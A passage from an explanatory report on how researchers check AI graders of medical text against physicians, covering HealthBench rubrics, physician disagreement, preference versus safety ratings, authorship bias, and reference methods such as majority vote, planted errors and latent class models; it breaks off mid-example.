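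*VeriFact* is the exception, and its results were worse on human-written text. Even after the researchers made the task easier by merging the two negative labels, the AI grader matched the reference on only about 79% of statements from the doctors' accounts. Missing information is a more likely reason than bias. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards that weren't in the dataset, and the physicians who checked their statements also agreed less, 67% to 73% of the time with all three labels. The study doesn't test for a preference, because it assessed whether the record supported each statement, not which account was better.

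A further test of the Mayo surgical chatbot could separate these explanations. Nurses could answer a sample of the same patients' questions using the same approved material, and blinded physicians and the AI grader could sort the nurses' and the chatbot's answers into the existing categories. If agreement comes from narrow questions and a complete source, the grader should match the physicians about as often on the nurses' answers as on the chatbot's. If the grader rejects many of the nurses' answers that the physicians accept, the 93.1% figure depended partly on the absence of human-written answers.

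## How far physicians agree with one another, and what sways them

An AI grader's close agreement with physicians means little unless physicians agree reasonably well with one another. One of the largest datasets on their agreement comes from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. The Decoder reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it.

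### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria and an AI grader applies them

Each HealthBench conversation ends with a user's message, and the AI system under test writes the reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading replies, 48,562 in all according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. An AI grader decides only whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*).

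Suppose a parent writes that a child has swallowed a button battery. Three criteria give points for sending the family to an emergency department (+10), warning against making the child vomit (+6) and asking when it happened (+4). A fourth deducts points for suggesting that the family wait at home (−9). A reply that meets only the first and third criteria scores 14/20, or 0.70. A reply that meets the first three but also says the family can wait at home if the child seems well scores (20 − 9)/20, or 0.55.

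The criteria reflect the health systems their writers know. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. On the criteria they modified, 17.7% of the AI grader's verdicts differed from those it gave under a plain translation. When it graded again without any such changes, 7.3% of its verdicts differed.

A rubric can also miss errors that its writers did not foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted medical errors in AI replies without consulting the criteria, then had an AI grader score the original and altered replies. The scores often stayed the same. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high did not visibly change the score, because no criterion covered the dose. More specific criteria helped only where they named a fact for the grader to check.

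### How physicians checked the grader

OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on whether replies met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader reached a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes.

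Macro F1 is the average of two agreement scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians judging the same reply disagreed in about 22% of cases. In 100 typical cases, both physicians would therefore mark the criterion as met in about 66, both would mark it as not met in about 12, and they would disagree in about 22.

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
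|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 |

For "met", F1 is 2 × 66 / (77 + 77) = 0.86. For "not met", it is 2 × 12 / (23 + 23) = 0.52, so when one physician says a reply fails a criterion, a second agrees only about half the time. The average of the two scores is 0.69, close to GPT-4.1's result. Two graders who answered at random at these rates would get 0.50. Cohen's kappa for the table is 0.38.

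The comparison covers only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations, so it shows little about how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands written for individual cases. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians apply case-specific criteria to 911 items. The pairs agreed on 75.6%, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians, but had a higher kappa of 0.51 because their verdicts were more evenly divided between "met" and "not met".

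OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a harder set of 525 tasks from clinicians' work, and replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 as its grader, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). A newer grader isn't necessarily better. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that uses the same kind of check, compared AI graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts.

| AI grader | Macro F1, mostly junior physicians | Macro F1, mostly senior physicians |
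|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| The benchmark's own grader | 0.844 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.1 did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. All three graders agreed more with the group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, than with the group of 45, mostly attending physicians. For GPT-5.1, the choice of physician group mattered more than the choice between the first two graders.

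### Physicians' answers under the AI grader

OpenAI said in 2025 that its latest models outperformed doctors under HealthBench's grader. On HealthBench Professional, physicians from the relevant specialties wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. They scored 43.7 out of 100, compared with 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4, which also grades the answers. The table shows the scores by type of task, as OpenMFM reports them.

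| | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

Both the physicians and GPT-5.4 alone did worst on writing. The clinical version of the same model scored almost 30 points higher there than the plain model, so most of its lead over the physicians on writing must come from the way OpenAI set it up. The rubrics may expect a format or details that neither an unaided physician nor the plain model supplies. On consultations, where the set-up made no difference, the model led the physicians by about eight points.

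Self-preference could have raised GPT-5.4's score, but it can't explain why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also beat the physicians, with 47.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, about the same as the physicians. The physicians earned fewer than half of the available points even though other physicians had written the criteria. This is partly because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, about a third of them from deliberate attempts to make its models fail. It may also be because a physician answering a question doesn't think of everything a colleague would include in the criteria.

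In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and also rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above physicians' answers on every criterion. So the AI grader isn't the only reason physicians' answers do badly on OpenAI's tests. But OpenAI was testing its own product and doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each answer.

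### Where the disagreement lies

Borgohain and Mariathas used the data from the grader check to find out why physicians disagree. The data consist of 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The researchers fitted a model that splits the variation in the verdicts into three parts.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
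|---|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row measures how much physicians differ in leniency. Its square root is 0.066, so a typical physician says "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than the average one. Differences in leniency therefore account for little of the disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

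The remaining 81.8% includes differences in the quality of the replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for reply quality. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, both physicians will say so, and that variation also ends up in the remainder. Borgohain and Mariathas come close to treating it all as disagreement when they describe it as noise in physicians' judgement.

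A rough calculation separates the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the probability that two of them disagree, so it is 0.22 / 2 = 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for leniency leaves about 58% for other disagreement. The other 23 points or so of the remainder come from differences between replies that physicians saw in the same way.

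The disagreement is hard to interpret because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. In those cases, a split is one against one, with no majority to show which verdict is unusual. Two agreeing verdicts don't prove that a case is clear either. If physicians as a whole are evenly divided on a case, two of them will still agree half the time by chance.

Two different situations would therefore produce the same 22%. Physicians could be evenly divided on 44% of cases and unanimous on the rest, or about one physician in eight could dissent on every case. In the first situation, a hospital could find the contested cases and send them to a larger panel, but that would not help in the second. Distinguishing between the two situations requires many more graders per case.

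No physician judged the same case twice, so the data also can't separate a physician's settled view from a passing one. A physician may always want a reply to mention side effects, or may just have been tired that afternoon. Borgohain and Mariathas guess that inconsistency could be a large part of the remainder, based on a study of a different task, in which pathologists who looked at a biopsy again repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal-looking cells) only 53% of the time.

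The researchers looked for other explanations with little success. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference in the rate of disagreement. Physicians disagreed somewhat more about criteria that called for a value judgement, but the wording and length of the texts together explained only about 1% of the variation. Physicians agreed more on very good replies than on borderline ones, though this is partly true by definition, since a reply counts as borderline when physicians' verdicts on it differ.

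### Missing context and real medical uncertainty

The clearest lead on why physicians disagreed was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Another question could resolve reducible uncertainty, such as when a user asks about a drug without mentioning a pregnancy. Uncertainty is irreducible when medicine has no settled answer, even if the doctor knows everything about the patient.

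| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of a dispute (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06), while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (0.82 to 1.25). Physicians can easily agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is unclear, but when a fact about the patient is missing, each has to decide whether the reply should have asked for it or given advice straight away. The two clinicians who graded answers to unfinished HealthBench messages may have differed for the same reason.

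The comparison is observational, and the researchers don't report adjusting for which criterion was being graded. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30%, so some of the effect may come from the criteria rather than the gaps in the conversations. The labels also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so although filling in the missing facts would be worthwhile, most disputes would probably remain.

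### MOOVE: the answer clinicians prefer and the answer they consider safe

Physicians may agree on which answer is better for reasons that have little to do with safety. MOOVE, a platform run from the Swiss university EPFL, makes it possible to check this because clinicians choose the better of two anonymous answers and score both from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A harmlessness score of −1 or −2 means the clinician saw a real danger.

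*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, analysed 18,685 choices by 736 clinicians. Their later paper, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), extended this analysis to 26,804 choices. The clinicians' favourite model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Across the twelve models in their table, the rank correlation between being preferred and having fewer harmlessness failures is only 0.06. (One of their charts shows −0.64, which doesn't match the table.) Leaving out GPT-OSS-120B raises the correlation to 0.38, so one model strongly affects the result. The models also answered different questions. Some had to interpret heart tracings, and clinicians marked between a third and a half of those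 answers as failures. Other models were given no images. The researchers warn against using the table to compare models.

Better evidence comes from 5,168 choices in which the same clinician scored both answers. The table compares the preferred answer's score with the rejected answer's score.

| Criterion | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
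| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of choices the preferred answer was no safer than the other, but nearly all of those were ties. When clinicians did see a difference in harmlessness, they preferred the safer answer 93% of the time, and when they saw a difference in accuracy, they preferred the more accurate one 97% of the time. So they rarely chose an answer they considered more dangerous. But we can't tell from a preference whether safety influenced the choice, or whether the preferred answer was safe, since it may only have been the less dangerous of two dangerous answers.

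When safety didn't decide between answers, physicians chose on other qualities. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit in which higher is better) of 0.588 compared with 0.551. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but that label hardly fits completeness, since an answer that leaves out a warning is both incomplete and unsafe. Physicians also chose longer answers more often, as did those who compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models.

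The safety scores may not be independent of the preferences either. In *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), which also uses MOOVE data, clinicians scored their preferred answers higher on all seven criteria, by 0.48 points for fairness and up to 1.05 for relevance and completeness. Few medical answers can differ much in fairness, so some clinicians probably decided which answer they liked and then scored it higher on everything. This would make the 93% look better than it should.

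When an AI grader tested on the same platform chose between answers, it matched the clinicians' consensus with a kappa of 0.232. Individual clinicians averaged 0.320, and the grader did better than about 40% of them. But its harmlessness scores for preferred and rejected answers differed by only 0.03 points on average, compared with 0.76 for the clinicians, so its scores would have been almost useless for telling which answer was safer.

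### Agreement on the better answer, but not on the errors

Graders can be nearly unanimous about which of two answers is better and still disagree about what is wrong with the other. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions about medicines that staff, mostly at a German university hospital, had sent to the hospital's drug information centre. Three physicians compared the centre's answers with ChatGPT's. They had been practising for one, four and 23 years, and the most experienced was a specialist in clinical pharmacology.

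| | 1 year | 4 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found an error in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Found an error in ChatGPT's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943 for the preferences but only 0.486 for the errors. The first figure results from counting every question twice, once for each answer. Calculated over the 70 questions, alpha would be about zero, because almost every vote went to the physicians and so the votes hardly varied. The percentages show this near-unanimity more clearly.

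The three graders disagreed substantially about errors. The specialist found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and the physician with four years' experience found them in 23, so that physician must have passed at least 16 answers that the specialist faulted. The number of answers flagged didn't rise consistently with experience, since the least experienced grader flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the middle one did. The three agreed on the quality of the language less than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.160.

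Errors can't be the only reason for the preference, because the specialist found nothing factually wrong in 31 of ChatGPT's answers and still preferred the physicians' answer every time. The physicians' answers may have been more useful, since all three graders gave them a median of 5 out of 5 for the quality of the information and gave ChatGPT's a median of 2. Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were also glaring, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The questions were in German and the model was ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 version that OpenAI has since replaced, so the result doesn't show how current models would do.

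Clinicians also disagree about whether a known error matters. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The reviewers said yes 80.3% of the time. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 of 117 errors (69.2%) and split on the other 36. Two people saying yes at random at the same rate would agree about 68% of the time. These figures imply that both reviewers dismissed only five errors. Much of the disagreement was about four of the 13 types of error, so reviewers may have agreed more often about the rest.

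Physicians also have trouble agreeing on omissions. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians' agreement on whether an answer told the patient about risks was between 0.24 and 0.43, depending on the format, far lower than for correctness. To judge a missing warning, a grader has to decide whether the answer needed one. Clinicians' general preferences are therefore a much more consistent reference than their lists of faults, although the faults matter more for safety.

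### Suspected and disclosed authorship

The three graders of the drug questions were supposed to be blinded, but they correctly identified 98.6% to 100% of ChatGPT's answers. Its answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the other answers. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the verdicts, and they cite evidence of a bias against medical advice labelled as AI-generated. The graders also co-wrote the study.

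Graders who recognise an AI answer don't always mark it down. The Kenyan family physicians may have recognised the AI answers too, yet they strongly preferred them to the doctors'. Neither study varied what graders believed about the author, so neither can show how much that belief mattered. A grader who correctly guesses that ChatGPT wrote an answer may mark it down for that reason, or may have recognised it by faults that deserve a low mark anyway.

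To separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text, researchers must give the same text different labels at random. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) did this with patients rather than clinicians in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. They surveyed 1,455 people, nearly all current or former patients of Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each person read up to three invented exchanges, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, which the survey attributed, sometimes falsely, to a doctor, to an AI system or to no one.

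Patients rated the AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies for satisfaction, on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when the label named an AI system instead of a doctor, and this effect was about the same whoever had written the reply. With accurate labels, patients would therefore still be more satisfied with an AI reply than with a physician's, by about 0.17 points.

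The effect of the label is the more trustworthy finding because it comes from identical texts with randomly assigned labels. The preference for AI writing depends on only six texts, one by each author on each topic, and a different physician's reply about the scan might have changed it. Patient satisfaction was high under both labels, at 78% for the AI label and 82% for the doctor's.

Patients' ratings can't replace clinicians' ratings. Patients can judge whether a reply is kind and clear, but often not whether the advice is right, and clinicians may have professional reasons to trust or distrust an AI system that patients don't share. The same design would work with clinicians, who would score identical treatment plans under randomly assigned authorship labels. If the labels changed their scores for clarity but not for safety, suspected authorship would be a minor problem for validation.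 If the labels changed their safety scores, any study in which clinicians can guess the author would measure their opinion of AI along with the quality of the text.

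## Methods for deciding whose judgement is the reference

Before researchers can report how often an AI grader was right, they must decide whose verdicts count as correct. They usually choose the clinicians', even though two physicians disagree on about a fifth of HealthBench cases and clinicians' guesses about who wrote a text may influence their grades. Other methods use evidence that doesn't depend on either side's grades, such as errors that researchers planted in the texts.

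### Majority vote and senior adjudication

For a majority vote, several clinicians grade each text and researchers count the most common verdict as correct. With numerical scores, they take the median. The method assumes that each clinician is right more often than wrong and that clinicians err independently. If three clinicians each grade 80% of texts correctly, at least two of them will be right on about 90% of texts (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

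When a fault is easy to miss, a panel's majority vote can find fewer errors than one clinician working alone. If each of three clinicians independently notices 40% of medication errors, at least two of them will notice only 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, or about 35%.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Kunming, China, in which three radiologists and the AI model Qwen3 proofread 300 real reports, each with at least one error. The radiologists had ten, six and three years' experience. A careful reader could find the errors without seeing the scan. For example, some reports had "left" for "right", or described a fracture in the findings and ruled it out in the conclusion. Of the 335 errors, the radiologists found and correctly classified 223, 178 and 152, respectively, while Qwen3 did so for 320.

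The three radiologists correctly identified errors 553 times in total, so two or more of them could have agreed on at most 276 of the errors. If their majority vote had been the reference, at least 44 of Qwen3's correct findings would have counted as false alarms.

Wang and colleagues used senior adjudication, in which two radiologists with 18 and 21 years' experience labelled every report independently and settled their differences by discussion. This method assumes that senior clinicians are more accurate, and that discussion leads to the correct label rather than to the more forceful colleague's opinion. It also works better when the senior clinicians review every text. At the Mayo Clinic, they reviewed only the replies on which the initial graders differed widely, so any mistake the initial graders shared stayed in the reference.

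Senior readers miss errors too. The two senior readers in Kunming labelled more than 95,000 reports from the main hospital. When one marked a report as faulty, the other did so about 79% of the time. Measured against their final labels, Qwen3 found 99% of the faulty reports, but about one in ten of the reports it flagged, roughly 500 in total, were sound. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors that both seniors missed, but Wang and colleagues don't describe rechecking them.

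### The alternative annotator test

A panel's verdict gives researchers something to compare an AI grader with, but not a pass mark. Even a good clinician won't match the rest of the panel every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the AI grader with each clinician in turn. In a clinical study, their procedure would have six steps:

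1. Have at least three clinicians and the AI grader assess the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.
2. Set one clinician aside. For each text, measure how well the AI grader's verdict fits the remaining clinicians' verdicts, and how well the absent clinician's verdict fits them. For categories, the fit is the share of remaining clinicians who gave the same verdict. For scores, it depends on the typical distance from theirs.
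3. Calculate the share of texts on which the AI grader fits at least as well as the absent clinician, and the share on which the clinician fits at least as well as the AI grader. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the AI grader's share is greater than the clinician's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI grading. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the human graders are experts and 0.1 when they are online crowd workers.
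5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every clinician, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. Accept the AI grader as a substitute if it wins against at least half of the clinicians, or against more of them if mistakes would be costly.

Suppose three clinicians grade 100 summaries. With Dr A set aside, the AI grader fits the other two better than Dr A on 15 summaries, Dr A fits better on 10, and they tie on 75. The AI grader's share is 0.90 and Dr A's is 0.85. Subtracting the AI grader's share from Dr A's gives −0.05, and the standard deviation of the difference from text to text is 0.5. The test statistic is

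t = (−0.05 − 0.2) / (0.5 / √100) = −5

which is far beyond what chance would produce, so the AI grader wins against Dr A. Without the allowance, t would be only −1 and the result would be inconclusive.

An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Suppose each of the three clinicians agrees with the other two more closely than the AI grader does on 18 summaries and less closely on 9. The AI grader would still pass, with t = −2.1 against each clinician, after the correction for three tests. A hospital that wants an AI grader at least as good as its own staff should choose a much smaller allowance, which requires more texts.

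Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets. The one medical dataset contains photographs of skin lesions that six trained people had scored for signs of melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six and GPT-4o against none, although their scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.73 and 0.67). The models did well on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model could therefore pass the test overall and still be weak on a feature a dermatologist needs to know about.

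No AI grader is likely to pass the test when the clinicians disagree widely, because no verdict then reliably fits the rest of the panel. The test also works poorly when different clinicians grade different texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to that situation. The adapted test repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and at least three human verdicts on each, replaces one of these verdicts with the AI grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The AI grader passes if the data show that disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

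On this version of the test, 18 AI models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model had its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the graders agree so little that an AI model has little to match. Even this version couldn't use most HealthBench cases, because they have only two physicians' verdicts each.

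### Why these tests are circular

Suppose three clinicians read the invented discharge summary that gives the furosemide dose as 80 mg instead of 40 mg. All three miss the error and pass the summary, but the AI grader fails it. The researchers then set aside each clinician in turn and compare that clinician's grade and the AI grader's with the grades of the other two. The AI grader does worse in all three comparisons, even though it is right, because the clinicians all made the same mistake.

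Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal grader in their test always gives the panel's majority verdict, or its average score on a numerical scale. The test can therefore show that an AI grader reproduces the panel's opinion better than an individual clinician does, but not that it is better than the panel. If a panel is right about 90% of texts in a pass-or-fail task, an AI grader that was always right would agree with it only 90% of the time, while one that copied all the panel's verdicts, including its mistakes, would agree 100% of the time.

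This problem affects every measure that takes clinicians as the reference, including the decision-impact analysis of the German hospital documents. It also affects the dermatology study, where the specialists and Gemini disagreed about o3, and which of them was wrong depends on which is taken as the reference.

Genovese and colleagues describe a case in which the AI grader was apparently right. A GPT-4o grader and a human reviewer scored answers to medical questions, and an audit showed that the AI grader had caught mistakes that human review had missed, such as an answer that wrongly included drugs that aren't for asthma. The study's main measure was the average distance between the AI grader's scores and the human ones, so marking an answer down for such a mistake would have made the AI grader look less accurate.

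The circularity matters when a hospital wants to know whether a reply is safe, but it is harmless when the hospital wants to predict clinicians' opinions. For example, if the hospital wants to know which draft replies its doctors would send without editing, the doctors' verdict is correct by definition.

### Planted errors and harmless rewordings

Researchers can avoid the circularity by creating the right answer in advance. They take texts they believe to be correct, plant a serious error in some copies, and reword others without changing what matters clinically. Sensitivity is the share of planted errors that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless rewordings that it accepts. Both measures are needed because a grader that flagged every text would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

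*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI graders this way on pairs of chest X-ray reports, using *ReEvalMed* (2025), a benchmark whose criteria researchers wrote with clinicians. In 200 pairs, the second report has an error that could affect diagnosis or treatment. In the other 200, the second report differs from the first only in harmless ways. Each grader had to list the differences and say how serious each one was. The table shows six of the eight graders.

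| AI grader | Serious errors detected | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% |

Most of the graders caught nearly every serious error but also rejected many harmless changes. When Lu and colleagues split the task into two steps, first finding the differences and then rating them, the share of harmless changes accepted rose to 69.5% for GPT-5.1 and fell to 51.0% for Claude. How these models distinguish serious changes from trivial ones therefore depends heavily on the instructions. Developers have since released newer versions of the commercial models.

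The figures may understate how well some graders recognize rewording as harmless. The study credits a grader for a harmless pair only if it lists at least one insignificant difference, so a grader that correctly judged the pair harmless but found nothing worth listing would get no credit. This could help explain why MedGemma-4B's two percentages add up to only 58, when a grader that picked "serious" or "harmless" at random would average a total of 100.

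False alarms also matter more in practice than in a test where half of the reports have serious errors. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 reports had a serious error and the rest differed harmlessly from what another radiologist would write, GPT-5.1 would flag about 49 faulty reports and 546 sound ones, while Claude would flag about 46 faulty reports and 152 sound ones.

Planting errors still relies on clinicians' judgement, because someone has to decide which changes are serious. In the guidance they used to create training data, Lu and colleagues count changing "hepatic lesion in segment 7" to "right hepatic lobe lesion" as harmless. A surgeon planning to remove the lesion might disagree. But people make this decision before any grading, without knowing which grader it will favour.

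Planted errors can also be unrealistic. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee radiologist planted errors in 100 reports, and senior colleagues agreed to keep 397 of the errors, a median of four per report. In Kunming, fewer than 5% of real reports had any error, and those that did rarely had more than one. Graders may search harder when most of the texts contain many errors. Results also vary between tests, as the title of *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* suggests.

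Some studies test graders only on wrong answers or only on correct ones. In a study that Genovese and colleagues describe, researchers wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus, and five AI graders flagged almost all of them. The study had no matching correct answers, so it provides little evidence about how often the graders would wrongly flag those. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues reworded model answers about HIV, and GPT-4o gave the reworded versions between 4.7 and 5.0 points out of 5. However, GPT-4o had also done the rewording and could see the original answers while grading. The researchers had also chosen the grading prompt that gave the reworded answers the highest scores, so the high scores were partly due to the study's design.

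To learn whether clinicians or AI graders are more reliable, researchers need to have both grade the same altered texts. Lu and colleagues tested only AI graders.

### Blind review of disputed texts

To settle disagreements about real texts, where planted errors can't help, researchers can show new reviewers the texts on which clinicians and an AI grader gave different verdicts. The reviewers see each text, the patient's record, and both verdicts with the reasons for them, but not who gave which verdict. Someone first puts the reasons into the same format and length, because a fluent paragraph next to a hurried note would reveal which verdict was the AI's.

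For pass-or-fail grading, the disputed texts are enough to show which grader is more accurate. When both graders give the same verdict, they are either both right or both wrong, so those texts don't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they agree on 900 texts out of 1,000, and the reviewers side with the AI grader on 60 of the other 100 and with the clinicians on 40. The AI grader is then more accurate by (60 − 40) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. This lead could be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

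Reviewing only the disputed texts doesn't show how accurate the clinician or the AI system is, because both could have made the same mistakes on the 900 texts where they agreed. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of those 900, mixed in with the disputed texts so that they can't tell which are which.

The method assumes that reviewers can recognise a good reason. Clinician reviewers may share the first panel's habits, and a confident explanation can persuade them even when it is wrong. Both risks would be lower if reviewers gave their own verdict before reading the reasons, and found the passage in the record that supports their final choice.

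No study of clinical text seems to have carried out the whole procedure. In Kunming, the three radiologists rated Qwen3's explanations of errors without knowing their source, and gave them an average of 4.57 out of 5. They saw no competing explanations, so their ratings show that Qwen3's reasons were convincing but not whether those reasons would have won a dispute.

### Checks against images, diagnoses, outcomes and guidelines

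Evidence outside the text can settle some disputes. For a radiology report, the closest evidence is the scan. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists compared AI-written reports with the images from 97 examinations. They graded the original radiologist's findings by the same rubric instead of assuming they were correct. For *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists read reports on 100 X-rays and noted every visible abnormality a report left out and every claim the image didn't support.

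The RadRef researchers could then rank the human and AI reports on the same X-ray by the number of omissions, and check whether automatic scores produced the same ranking. They had to exclude any score that measures similarity to the radiologist's report, because the radiologist's report would always score perfectly and the AI report could never rank higher.

A diagnosis that a biopsy or laboratory test later confirmed is stronger evidence than an image, which two radiologists can misread in the same way. Researchers would take past cases and have doctors and AI systems write assessments using only what was known at the time. They would then check whether clinicians or AI graders more often gave the higher score to the assessment that named the confirmed disease. This method works for diagnosis but not for tone or clarity. It is also unfair to a doctor who sensibly considered a common disease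 first in a patient who turned out to have a rare one. Patients who have biopsies aren't typical, so the result might be different among patients with milder illness.

Occasionally a calculation can settle which grade is correct. One of the HIV questions that Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues used gives the data needed to calculate a screening test's negative predictive value, the probability that a person with a negative result is free of the disease. Some models' answers contained a wrong number or a claim that the value couldn't be calculated. A grader that accepted those answers would be wrong, even if a panel agreed with it.

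Treatment plans are harder to check against outcomes because each patient receives only one plan. If a man with psoriasis improves on his dermatologist's plan, nobody learns how he would have done on o3's. A fair comparison would require a randomised trial large enough to detect a difference. The studies of cancer patients' messages and German hospital documents concerned real patients but included no check against outcomes.

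Using guidelines as the reference is quicker, and the AI grader built on *BMJ Best Practice* takes this approach. To settle a dispute about a standard dose, for example, someone who doesn't know the graders' verdicts would compare the text with the version of the guideline in force on the day the text was written.

### Estimating error rates without a reference

Medicine has long faced a similar problem with diagnostic tests, because some diseases, such as tuberculosis in children, have no test that is always right. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy in Childhood Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2016) used a latent class model, which treats the true diagnosis as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between tests. The model used the results of five imperfect tests on 749 South African children to estimate that 27% had the disease and how accurate each test was.

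*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a model for observers who record different answers about the same patient. For pass-or-fail grading, the model uses verdicts from at least three graders on the same texts. It estimates the share of texts that are faulty and, for each grader, the probability of flagging a faulty text and of flagging a sound one. The correct answers don't have to be known in advance, because accurate graders tend to agree and independent mistakes rarely coincide.

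The calculation alternates between two steps. It begins with a guess, for example that 20% of summaries are faulty and that each of three graders flags 80% of faulty summaries and 10% of sound ones. Suppose two graders flag a summary and the third passes it.

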